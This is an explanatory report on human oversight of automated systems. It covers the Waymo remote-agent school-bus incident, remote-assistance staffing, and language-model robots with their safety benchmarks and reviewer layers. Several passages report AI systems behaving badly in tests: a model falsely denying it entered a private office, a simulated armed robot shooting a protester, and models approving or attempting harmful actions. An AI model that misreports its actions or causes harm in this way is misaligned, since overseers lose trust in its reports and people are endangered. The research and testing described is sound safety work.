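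A 2006 study that filmed drivers in 100 cars found that long glances away from the road roughly double the risk of a crash or near-crash in ordinary driving. A system that shortens these glances therefore probably prevents some crashes. But it might also make drivers more willing to use the automation, or leave them looking at the road without taking in what they see. No study has yet established how much camera monitoring reduces crashes in cars with partial automation.

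Monitoring seems to work better when somebody follows up the warnings. In a 2017 study of truck fleets, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues found that alarms in the cab reduced signs of drowsiness by about two-thirds, and alarms combined with feedback to the employer reduced them by about 95%. This study, too, measured warning signs rather than crashes, and a drowsy trucker's situation differs from a bored driver's. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it adopted a similar arrangement, in which a camera alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car and limited each operator to four hours at the wheel per shift.

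A private car has no supervisor to receive such reports, so monitoring its owner is mostly left to the software. Automatic braking for stopped vehicles may help these owners more than a better warning to look up. The NTSB notes that a recent federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers crashes like the two Ford ones. Uber's engineers made a comparable change. In a simulation of the Tempe crash with their revised software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time without operator action.

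## Answering a robotaxi's questions: the Austin school bus of January 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote agents who answer questions sent by its driverless cars. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. An agent in Michigan gave the car a wrong answer, and it then drove past the bus while students were getting on.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

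The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise.

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
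3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
6. The agent answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed, but Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in this situation. The bus's cameras recorded its surroundings, so there is little doubt that the signals were active and the answer was wrong.

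The preliminary report does not state why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, how long the answer took, or whether the car would have kept waiting without one. Shepardson (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also warned against guessing the cause before then. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

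### The recall was about a different fault

Waymo had already recalled its cars' software in December 2025 because the cars were passing school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the problem to an August software release and described no role for a remote agent. A car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

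Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, and by November 17 it had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus eight weeks later.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it solved the problem, but Waymo refused.

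On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

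The query could lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not yet determined what caused the later ones. If wrong answers from agents caused some of them, fixing the fault Waymo described in December could not have prevented those incidents.

Counts of such violations also depend on how they are detected. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have cameras that catch drivers who pass them, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but nobody has published the data needed to check this properly.

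### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, the agent advises the car while the software keeps control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human trucker.

Waymo's agents don't watch the cars, unlike the operator in Uber's test car. Waymo's letter to the US Senate describes what happens instead:

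- **The trigger.** The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone.
- **The agent.** The request goes to any free agent with a certificate for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
- **The answer.** It arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look. The car keeps driving itself or waiting in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before the agent responds.
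- **The car's response.** The software can use the answer or reject it. The agent then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Companies give their agents different views of the scene. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car is about to do. Motional's agents have access to the outside cameras and sensors but not to the cabin.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. Tesla allows this as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo does not use remote driving. Its agents can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had done this only in training.

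Connection delays are the main reason this difference matters. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and the steering command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 mph, the car would travel 6.7 metres in that half-second. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car sends a question about a parked bus.

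### When the machine is cautious and the person is wrong

In most of the experiments and crashes in earlier sections, a person failed to catch a machine's mistake. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, and an agent mistakenly let it proceed. Automation bias therefore describes the failure poorly, because the machine had not given the agent a wrong recommendation to follow.

The case also shows that referring a machine's decision to a human can fail even when the software flags uncertainty. The car sent its question to a trained person, and the outcome was worse than if it had waited.

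Waymo designed its cars to refuse unsafe path suggestions. In one of its videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is approaching, which the software can check with the car's own sensors. An answer about whether a bus's signals are active is much harder for the software to check, because its own reading of the signals was what needed confirming. The car's sensors could still have detected a child in the road, but drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child may step out too late for anyone to brake.

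A car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence instead of treating it as final. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer wrongly one time in 50, the typical HEART rate for a quick, routine task. In 1,000 such encounters:

- 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them.
- 100 buses do not, and agents correctly answer "No" for 98 of them.

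Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about one in six) are wrong. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates, and for a car that moves only after two agents independently answer "No".

| Software's estimate that the signals are active | Chance they are active after one "No" | Chance they are active after two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

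A "No" from a fairly reliable person is therefore weak grounds for moving if the software had good reason to stop. The NTSB has not published the software's estimate in the Austin case, so the table doesn't show what the right conclusion was there. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because one poor image may mislead both the person and the software.

A wrong "No" sends the car past children, which is far more dangerous than the wait caused by a wrong "Yes". A designer could let the car act on a "Yes" at once but require more evidence before it acts on a "No", such as a second opinion or a closer view of the stop arm. The extra waiting would annoy passengers and the drivers behind, but school buses rarely stop for long.

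### Why the agent may have answered "No"

Several explanations fit the known facts, and the evidence does not favour any one of them.

| Possible cause | What makes it plausible | What is unknown or counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | It asks two things at once, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active. It also leaves out that "No" may release the car | Training may have made both points clear |
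| Limited view | Three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus. The car faced east soon after sunrise, so there may have been glare | The weather was clear, and the stop arms stayed out. Investigators have not published the agent's view |
| Other cars passing | Four drivers had gone past, which could suggest that the signals were off | The agent may not have seen them |
| Time pressure | Waymo measures how long agents take | It also measures correctness, and withdraws an agent's certificate at once for a mistake. The time this answer took is not public |
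| Expectation | If most questions like this concern buses with their signals off, agents may come to expect that | Waymo has not published how often the right answer is "No" |

The agent may also have understood the scene but pressed the wrong button. These causes can combine. For example, someone who glimpses a bus through glare, with traffic flowing past it, has more reason to guess if they also feel rushed.

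A slow connection is a less likely cause. The bus's signals were active when the car stopped and still active when it drove off, so video delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown them active. A long freeze in the video could have mattered, but nobody has reported one.

Investigators could narrow down the causes by showing the same images and question to other trained agents. If many of them also answered "No", the problem would more likely be the view or the wording, and retraining one person would do little. If almost all answered "Yes", a slip by this agent or the pressure of that morning would be more plausible. The test would have to include buses with and without active signals, because agents who saw only active signals would learn what to look for.

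### How many cars one person can serve

A company can run a driverless fleet cheaply only if each agent serves many cars. Researchers who study the control of several robots call this number the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed the idea in the early 2000s, and a common version of the formula is:

```
fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time
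```

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If each forklift runs alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of help, one person can serve ten.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. But many of those cars were parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If a moving car averages 15 mph, about 1,590 cars were moving at a time, or 23 per agent.

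With a fan-out of 23, a car's neglect time must be at least 22 times the interaction time. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents will fall behind when each car needs help more often than about once every 11 minutes.

The same limit can be worked out in miles without assuming a speed. The fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour an agent works.

| Agent's time per request | Most frequent requests, with agents always busy | With agents busy half the time |
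|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One every 0.9 miles | One every 1.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | One every 2.8 miles | One every 5.7 miles |
| 2 minutes | One every 11 miles | One every 23 miles |

These are only upper limits on how often agents could help. A fleet that needed help every 300 miles would also fit Waymo's staffing if its agents spent most of their shift waiting. The 70 agents also include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, which lowers the limits somewhat. The staffing figures therefore don't show how autonomous the cars are. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often agents give an answer that changes what a car does.

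The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for bursts of requests. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars had sent a spike of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and that the backlog delayed some answers. If 700 cars each send a question to 70 agents at once, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, the last car waits about five minutes. If each question takes two minutes, it waits about 20 minutes.

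A bigger fleet needs more agents or fewer requests per car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) already covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles. Waymo told the Senate that better software has steadily reduced requests per mile but gave no figures.

Fan-out also doesn't measure whether agents answer correctly. If agents cut their time per request from 30 seconds to 20, each could serve about 34 moving cars instead of 23. The company would save money immediately, but agents might occasionally give a wrong answer about a school bus. A company can avoid much of this conflict between speed and accuracy by allowing more time for the few questions where a mistake could hurt someone. If one request in 200 needed a second agent's opinion, that would add only about half a percent to the agents' work.

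### What the Senate inquiry found

The staffing figures come from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published on March 31, summarises their replies and some later correspondence.

| Company | Can a remote agent drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
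| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's conclusion that each company sets its own limit for an acceptable delay is fair, but it is unclear how dangerous this is. His report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no comparable threshold exists for remote assistance. The companies say their cars never need an agent to avoid a collision. Several also told Markey that a car that loses its connection will find a safe place to stop.

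But stopping can harm others. School Bus Fleet describes a police officer in Austin who was responding to a mass shooting and had to break off to move a stalled Waymo.

The inquiry also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas. About half of those on duty work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Markey's concern that overseas agents may be unfamiliar with traffic laws is reasonable, but the Austin case is poor evidence for it because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

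Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. No federal standard covers either arrangement.

All seven companies refused to say how often agents help their vehicles. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that raw numbers of requests reveal little because its cars resolve most of them alone. That last point is sound, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed a vehicle's driving plan, which would have excluded the requests that the cars resolved. Motional did disclose that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. Without the total, this doesn't show how often its cars need help.

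Markey also used the Austin case to question the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The case undercuts the broadest of these, such as Zoox's statement that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but Waymo had promised less, writing that its software "can" reject suggestions. One incident doesn't show how often cars accept bad answers. To estimate that, a regulator would need to know how many wrong answers agents gave and how many the software rejected.

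Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he was drafting a bill with rules on remote agents' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules are the most relevant to the Austin incident. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance contributed. Motional said it had had no such crash or near-miss. Waymo declined to give details in a letter dated February 17, five weeks after its car passed the bus. The NTSB published the agent's answer two weeks after the letter.

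## Robots that act on the output of a language model

The remote agent in Austin answered one question about a bus. A household robot could raise many more questions, because it takes instructions in everyday language and works in rooms its makers have never seen.

Engineers use language models to control these robots in two main ways. A language-model planner turns an instruction into a sequence of steps, which other software carries out. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The design affects how early a person can see a mistake coming.

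### One instruction, two designs

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when two bowls, one plastic and one metal, are on the counter. Heating the metal one could start a fire.

A planner would handle the instruction like this:

1. The model receives the instruction and a view or description of the kitchen.
2. It writes the next step, such as "pick up the plastic bowl".
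3. It calls a skill for that step, a piece of software that engineers wrote or trained beforehand.
4. The skill moves the arm.
5. The model checks new images to see whether the step worked, then tries again or moves on to opening the microwave.

A vision-language-action model can control a robot without writing any steps first. It outputs a short burst of movements for the arm and hand, receives new images and outputs the next burst. If it has to choose between bowls, the direction the hand moves may be the first visible sign of its choice. In January 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, described a system called Helix 02. Helix 02 combines a slower model that interprets the scene and the instruction with a faster one that sends new targets to the joints 200 times a second. An onlooker taken by surprise needs about 1.5 seconds to react, and in that time the faster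 model sends new targets 300 times.

| What a person could do | Planner that calls skills | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Read "pick up the metal bowl" before the arm moves | Approve the whole instruction, but not the choice of bowl |
| Answer a question | Choose between the bowls when the planner offers both | Only if engineers add a way to detect doubt and ask |
| Watch | Follow the written steps and the arm | Follow the arm |
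| Stop | Between steps or during one | At any moment, with little warning of what comes next |

Many current robots combine both designs. The system in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) pairs a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with a vision-language-action model. In Google DeepMind's example, a humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on a low shelf. On November 10, the company released a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as more dexterous and reliable.

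The planner also has to judge when a step is finished, and its judgments are still imprecise. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it correctly sorted video frames into five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. Its estimates of when a key event occurred, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 20 millilitres a second, that is about 19 millilitres too much or too little.

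General-purpose models can also control robots without a specialised action model. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave language models several levels of control, down to direct motor commands. These models are slow. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, cite an NVIDIA test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than a leading vision-language-action model but took about 285 times as long to respond. In their own experiments, a single tabletop task took about four minutes. At that speed, a person could read and approve every movement, but a company that relies on this for oversight would have to redesign its process once the robot gets faster.

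### How a robot can decide when to ask

A planner may pick the metal bowl without signalling uncertainty. Ren and colleagues, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, developed a method called KnowNo to make the planner ask instead. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then scores all five options, and the scores add up to 1.

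A high score doesn't guarantee a right answer, because language models are often confidently wrong. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to find out how low the right answer sometimes scores. In each of a set of practice situations, a person marks the right option and the software records the score the model gave it. The software then calculates a threshold:

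```
k = (number of practice situations + 1) × target success rate, rounded up
threshold = the k-th highest score that a right option received
```

Suppose the right options in nine practice situations scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-highest score is 0.30. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. It acts if exactly one option is left and asks for help otherwise.

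| Instruction | Highest scores | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the apple in the drawer" | Apple in the drawer 0.88 | One | Acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.48, metal bowl 0.41 | Two | Asks which bowl |
| "Warm up the soup" | Metal bowl 0.81, plastic tub 0.12 | One | Heats the metal bowl without asking |

The 80% comes from ranking the new situation with the nine old ones by the score of the right option. If the new situation comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. In the top eight, its right option scores at least 0.30, so the robot keeps that option. The method allows for the remaining cases, such as the soup, but can't identify them.

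The 80% is an average over all the sets of practice situations that someone might have collected, and an unlucky set would give a worse threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 situations and a stricter target. The software has to aim for a failure rate of about 11% to be 99% sure of failing at most 15% of the time. Labelling the examples took an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

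Longer tasks need a further change because the risk of error grows with each step. A robot that gets each step right 85% of the time, independently, would complete only about 20% of ten-step tasks. KnowNo therefore scores each practice task by the lowest confidence the language model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

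- **Similar situations.** Practice in an office kitchen doesn't cover a home with a toddler.
- **Correct answers from the person.** The Austin case shows that a trained agent can get a simple question wrong. If a robot asks in two-thirds of tasks and the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points.
- **A correct description of the scene.** If the camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the planner has no reason to ask.
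- **Successful movements.** The robot can choose the right bowl and drop it.

It also counts all failures equally. A robot that succeeds in 85% of tasks could meet its target while failing at every dangerous one, if those are rare. An engineer could collect separate practice situations for tasks involving knives, heat and medicine and set a stricter target for those tasks, but the robot would then ask more questions.

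Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots in an office kitchen and at a table where an arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences.

| | Office kitchen | Sorting toy food |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 85% | 75% |
| Robot had the right plan | 87% | 76% |
| Robot completed the task | 76% | 74% |
| Robot completed the task when it could not ask | 51% | 38% |
| Robot asked for help | 67% of tasks | 92% of tasks |

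The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot failed to carry out some of the correct plans. The robot asked for help often, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. It might ask less often in an ordinary home. Even so, someone who has to answer a question for most chores may start answering without looking.

Later methods reduce the number of questions the robot asks. James Mullen and Dinesh Manocha (2024) also scored whether each proposed action was possible in the scene. At a 70% success rate, this cut requests for help by more than a third compared with earlier methods. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2024) gave the planner written examples of how to reason about ambiguous and unsafe instructions before it scored its options. Anushri Dixit and colleagues (2024) applied conformal prediction to a robot's perception, for navigation rather than household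 planning. With any of these methods, a robot that asks for help still needs the person to answer correctly.

Google DeepMind now tests for this ability too. According to Parada, its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether the planner asks for human help when it is uncertain and whether it refuses unsafe actions. A good score reflects how often the planner asked for help in the test scenes, but doesn't guarantee that it will ask in a particular home.

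### Testing the robots' judgement

Many dangerous instructions are clear, so a method that detects ambiguity won't stop them. Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested how language models respond to such instructions in a 2025 study. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. Most approved taking a wheelchair or cane away from its user. The models only wrote answers, which no robot carried out. The models were also already old when the study appeared in a journal, since the researchers had first posted their results in 2024.

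Newer models do much better on written questions, but worse when they control a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't estimate how often robots would fail in homes. The results show that a model's safe answers in text are weak evidence of how it will act when it controls a robot. Training a model to refuse harmful requests won't prevent a failure like the one with the knife if the model hasn't recognised that a toddler is there.

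An earlier Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, showed a similar gap. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model of 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine a robot's limits, physics and camera images.

In September 2026 the research group Robocurve tested three AI systems on real robot arms in a benchmark called RoboHarm. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. The 97% in the Tom's Hardware headline, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026), is higher than these refusals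 imply, so it is probably based on a different way of counting attempts or leaves out some trials. The toaster task is a better test of judgement than the doll task, because stabbing a doll harms nobody.

Zhu and colleagues built a broader benchmark, RoboRisk, in which most of the instructions sound harmless. In one task, a user asks the robot to put a cup on a coaster, but a laptop lies between them. In another, the robot has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell. The researchers counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or created a clear danger, such as a knife passing over someone's hand. Between 9% and 77% of runs were harmful, depending on the model and setting. GPT-6 Astra carried milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

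Misleading text in the scene, such as a note telling the robot to put a power bank in water, rarely succeeded against the stronger models. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to manipulate it into unsafe behaviour. But the same model caused harm in 9% of RoboRisk's simulated runs. An overseer who mainly watches for malicious instructions would miss most of these cases, because the danger came from how the robot carried out an ordinary chore.

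Models can also behave very differently in the same situation. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated an armed delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while three other models never shot anyone. The result matters even for unarmed robots if their model runs in the cloud, because the provider may replace the model, and an operator's experience with the old one may then no longer be a good guide.

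### When the robot explains itself

Robots with language models can describe what they are doing. If a robot announces that it is picking up a metal bowl, someone nearby has a chance to object. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page describes robots that explain their approach while they act and let people redirect them in plain language. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the action model writes out its reasoning between movements, which partly makes up for the missing list of steps.

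An explanation can also make a wrong choice more convincing. The best evidence so far comes from studies of chatbots. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the AI gave sources. In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate.

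These results may not carry over fully to robots. Someone standing in the kitchen can check the robot's explanation against the bowl in its hand more easily than they could check a chatbot's claim about history. In Holbrook's drone experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds about as often as a box-shaped machine that displayed text, so speech alone may not make a robot much more persuasive. But the humanoid offered only an opinion, whereas a language model can give a plausible reason for almost any choice.

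A robot's report of what it did may also be false. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Anyone who reviews a robot's work therefore needs a record that the language model didn't write, such as camera footage or a log of the robot's position.

Studies of trained operators supervising language-model robots seem rare. The benchmarks above measure what the robot does, not whether a person watching would have caught its mistakes. A useful experiment would train operators for several weeks, then have them supervise a robot through hundreds of ordinary chores with a few dangerous steps inserted. Half the operators would hear the robot's explanations and half would see only its plan, to test whether the explanations help operators catch the dangerous steps.

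### The person behind a home humanoid

Sometimes a person, rather than the model, controls the robot. In October 2025 the humanoid maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores that NEO couldn't do by itself, owners could schedule a session with a 1X employee, who would control it remotely using a virtual-reality headset. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried the robot that month, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

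Waymo's agents advise a car that controls its own motion, but NEO's remote operator controls the robot's movements, so connection delay matters much more for NEO. If video and commands each took a quarter of a second to arrive, a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 25 centimetres before a correction reached it. Slow movements and a soft, light body reduce the harm this can cause.

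Under 1X's access controls, owners would approve each session, and could mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people in the video. These measures protect privacy, but they can also hide something the operator needs to see, such as a child behind the robot. The operator can tell a metal bowl from a plastic one, but is unlikely to know which pills belong to which member of the family.

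Remote sessions also produce examples for training the robot's model. Once the model learns the easy chores, the operator is left with the rare and awkward ones, as Bainbridge predicted for control rooms. The business depends on this shift, because a robot that always needs an operator saves no labour.

Hansen and Xu tested their planner with a remote human in place of the action model, so the language model decided on the steps and a person carried them out. That person might notice a bad step sooner than someone watching a screen. They might also just follow the planner's instructions, as many people did with the robots in earlier experiments, and then be blamed for the result.

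### A safety layer that ignores the model

Engineers can limit what a robot does, regardless of what its model outputs, by placing conventional software and hardware between the model and the motors. This layer can cap the speed of each joint, reject movements outside a permitted space, and include the force limits and person-detecting sensors that protect factory workers.

The Oxford Martin School essay *AI robots can go rogue* argues for this separation. It calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The argument is strong because these measures work even when the model is wrong, and engineers can test them without predicting everything the model might do.

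A language model can provide some of the same protection, but with less certainty. Hansen and Xu report that their planner stopped a humanoid when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear. They don't give a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which a safety function under ISO 10218 would need. Without one, the planner can serve as an extra stop but not as the safety function, much like the obstacle detector that Ding and colleagues left out of their safety case. A humanoid can also fall when it stops, a problem left to the unfinished standard ISO 25785-1.

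Homes make the conventional layer harder to design than factories do. A robot can't hand someone a cup if its arms may never come close to a person, so it has to rely on low force and speed, with limits that also suit a hand holding a knife or hot soup. And some mistakes involve no excessive force or speed at all:

| The robot's mistake | Would limits on force, speed and space stop it? | Another safeguard that could |
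|---|---|---|
| Swings its arm towards someone's face | Yes, or they would soften the impact | None needed if the limits are right |
| Pulls too hard on a jammed drawer | Yes | None needed if the limits are right |
| Carries milk over a power strip | No, the path is clear | A rule about carrying liquids near electrical equipment |
| Puts the metal bowl in the microwave | No, the movement is normal | A question to the user |
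| Brings a toddler a knife | No, if it moves slowly and gently | A locked knife drawer |
| Hands over several pills instead of one | No | A dispenser that releases one dose |

Zhu and colleagues observed the last mistake in a simulation, when Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one, an error that would not trigger any collision detector.

Researchers have therefore begun to add a second layer that checks what an action means. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Safety Chip, a system that blocks actions that break rules about the order of events. For example, an engineer could forbid the robot to start the microwave before it has removed any metal. Such rules are dependable as long as the robot recognises the objects correctly, but somebody has to anticipate each hazard.

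LEASH, the system that Zhu and colleagues propose, uses another AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer looks at the camera images and gives a safety score to the task, each proposed action, and operations that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper. If the score is too low, the software blocks the action and the planner has to find a different one. The planner also receives the written safety policy that the reviewer applies.

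| Model controlling the robot | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on a real arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11%, 0% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18%, 1% | 5, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61%, 13% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3, 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9%, 6% | 2, 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10, 5 |

For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the reviews added less than 2% to the time a task took and cost about half a cent, so LEASH is worth having. For the stronger models, it probably catches more than a tired person would. But the evidence falls far short of what machine-safety engineers require. Thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 21%. The simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra and LEASH total about 19 hours, but showing performance level d through testing alone would take about three million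 hours without a dangerous failure.

The real arm also avoided some harm by not completing tasks. With LEASH, four of the models safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks but never completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Refusing those requests is sensible, but a robot that can't work near people's hands would be of limited use in a kitchen.

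Google DeepMind's model card for its planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Fetching medicine seems to fall under this ban, and cooking with knives and hot oil might too.

A person's approval might not prevent the mistake with the pills. A prompt such as "Give Dad his evening tablets?" looks right even if the robot is holding the wrong bottle or has miscounted, so the person would have to read the label and count the tablets to catch the error. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at the set time is more reliable because it leaves the robot nothing to choose. ISO 12100 likewise puts safer design ahead of relying on someone's attention. This works for medicine because a family knows the hazard in advance, but it isn't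 possible to build a similar safeguard for every object in a house.

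## People approving the actions of software agents

Few people have supervised a language-model robot for long, but developers and office workers supervise software agents every day. A software agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks on a computer. Coding agents edit files and run commands, while computer-use agents click and type in a browser. Both turn an instruction into a series of actions, as a robot's planner does, and both often need a person's permission before taking the next one. Users of these agents provide far more evidence than robot operators do about how well people oversee a language model's actions.

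### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code.

1. The model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the branches.
2. The agent's software checks whether the action needs permission. Reading a file usually doesn't.
3. If it does, the software pauses the agent and shows the user the command.
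4. The user allows it once, allows all similar commands from then on, or refuses.
5. The software runs the command or reports the refusal to the model, which then tries something else.

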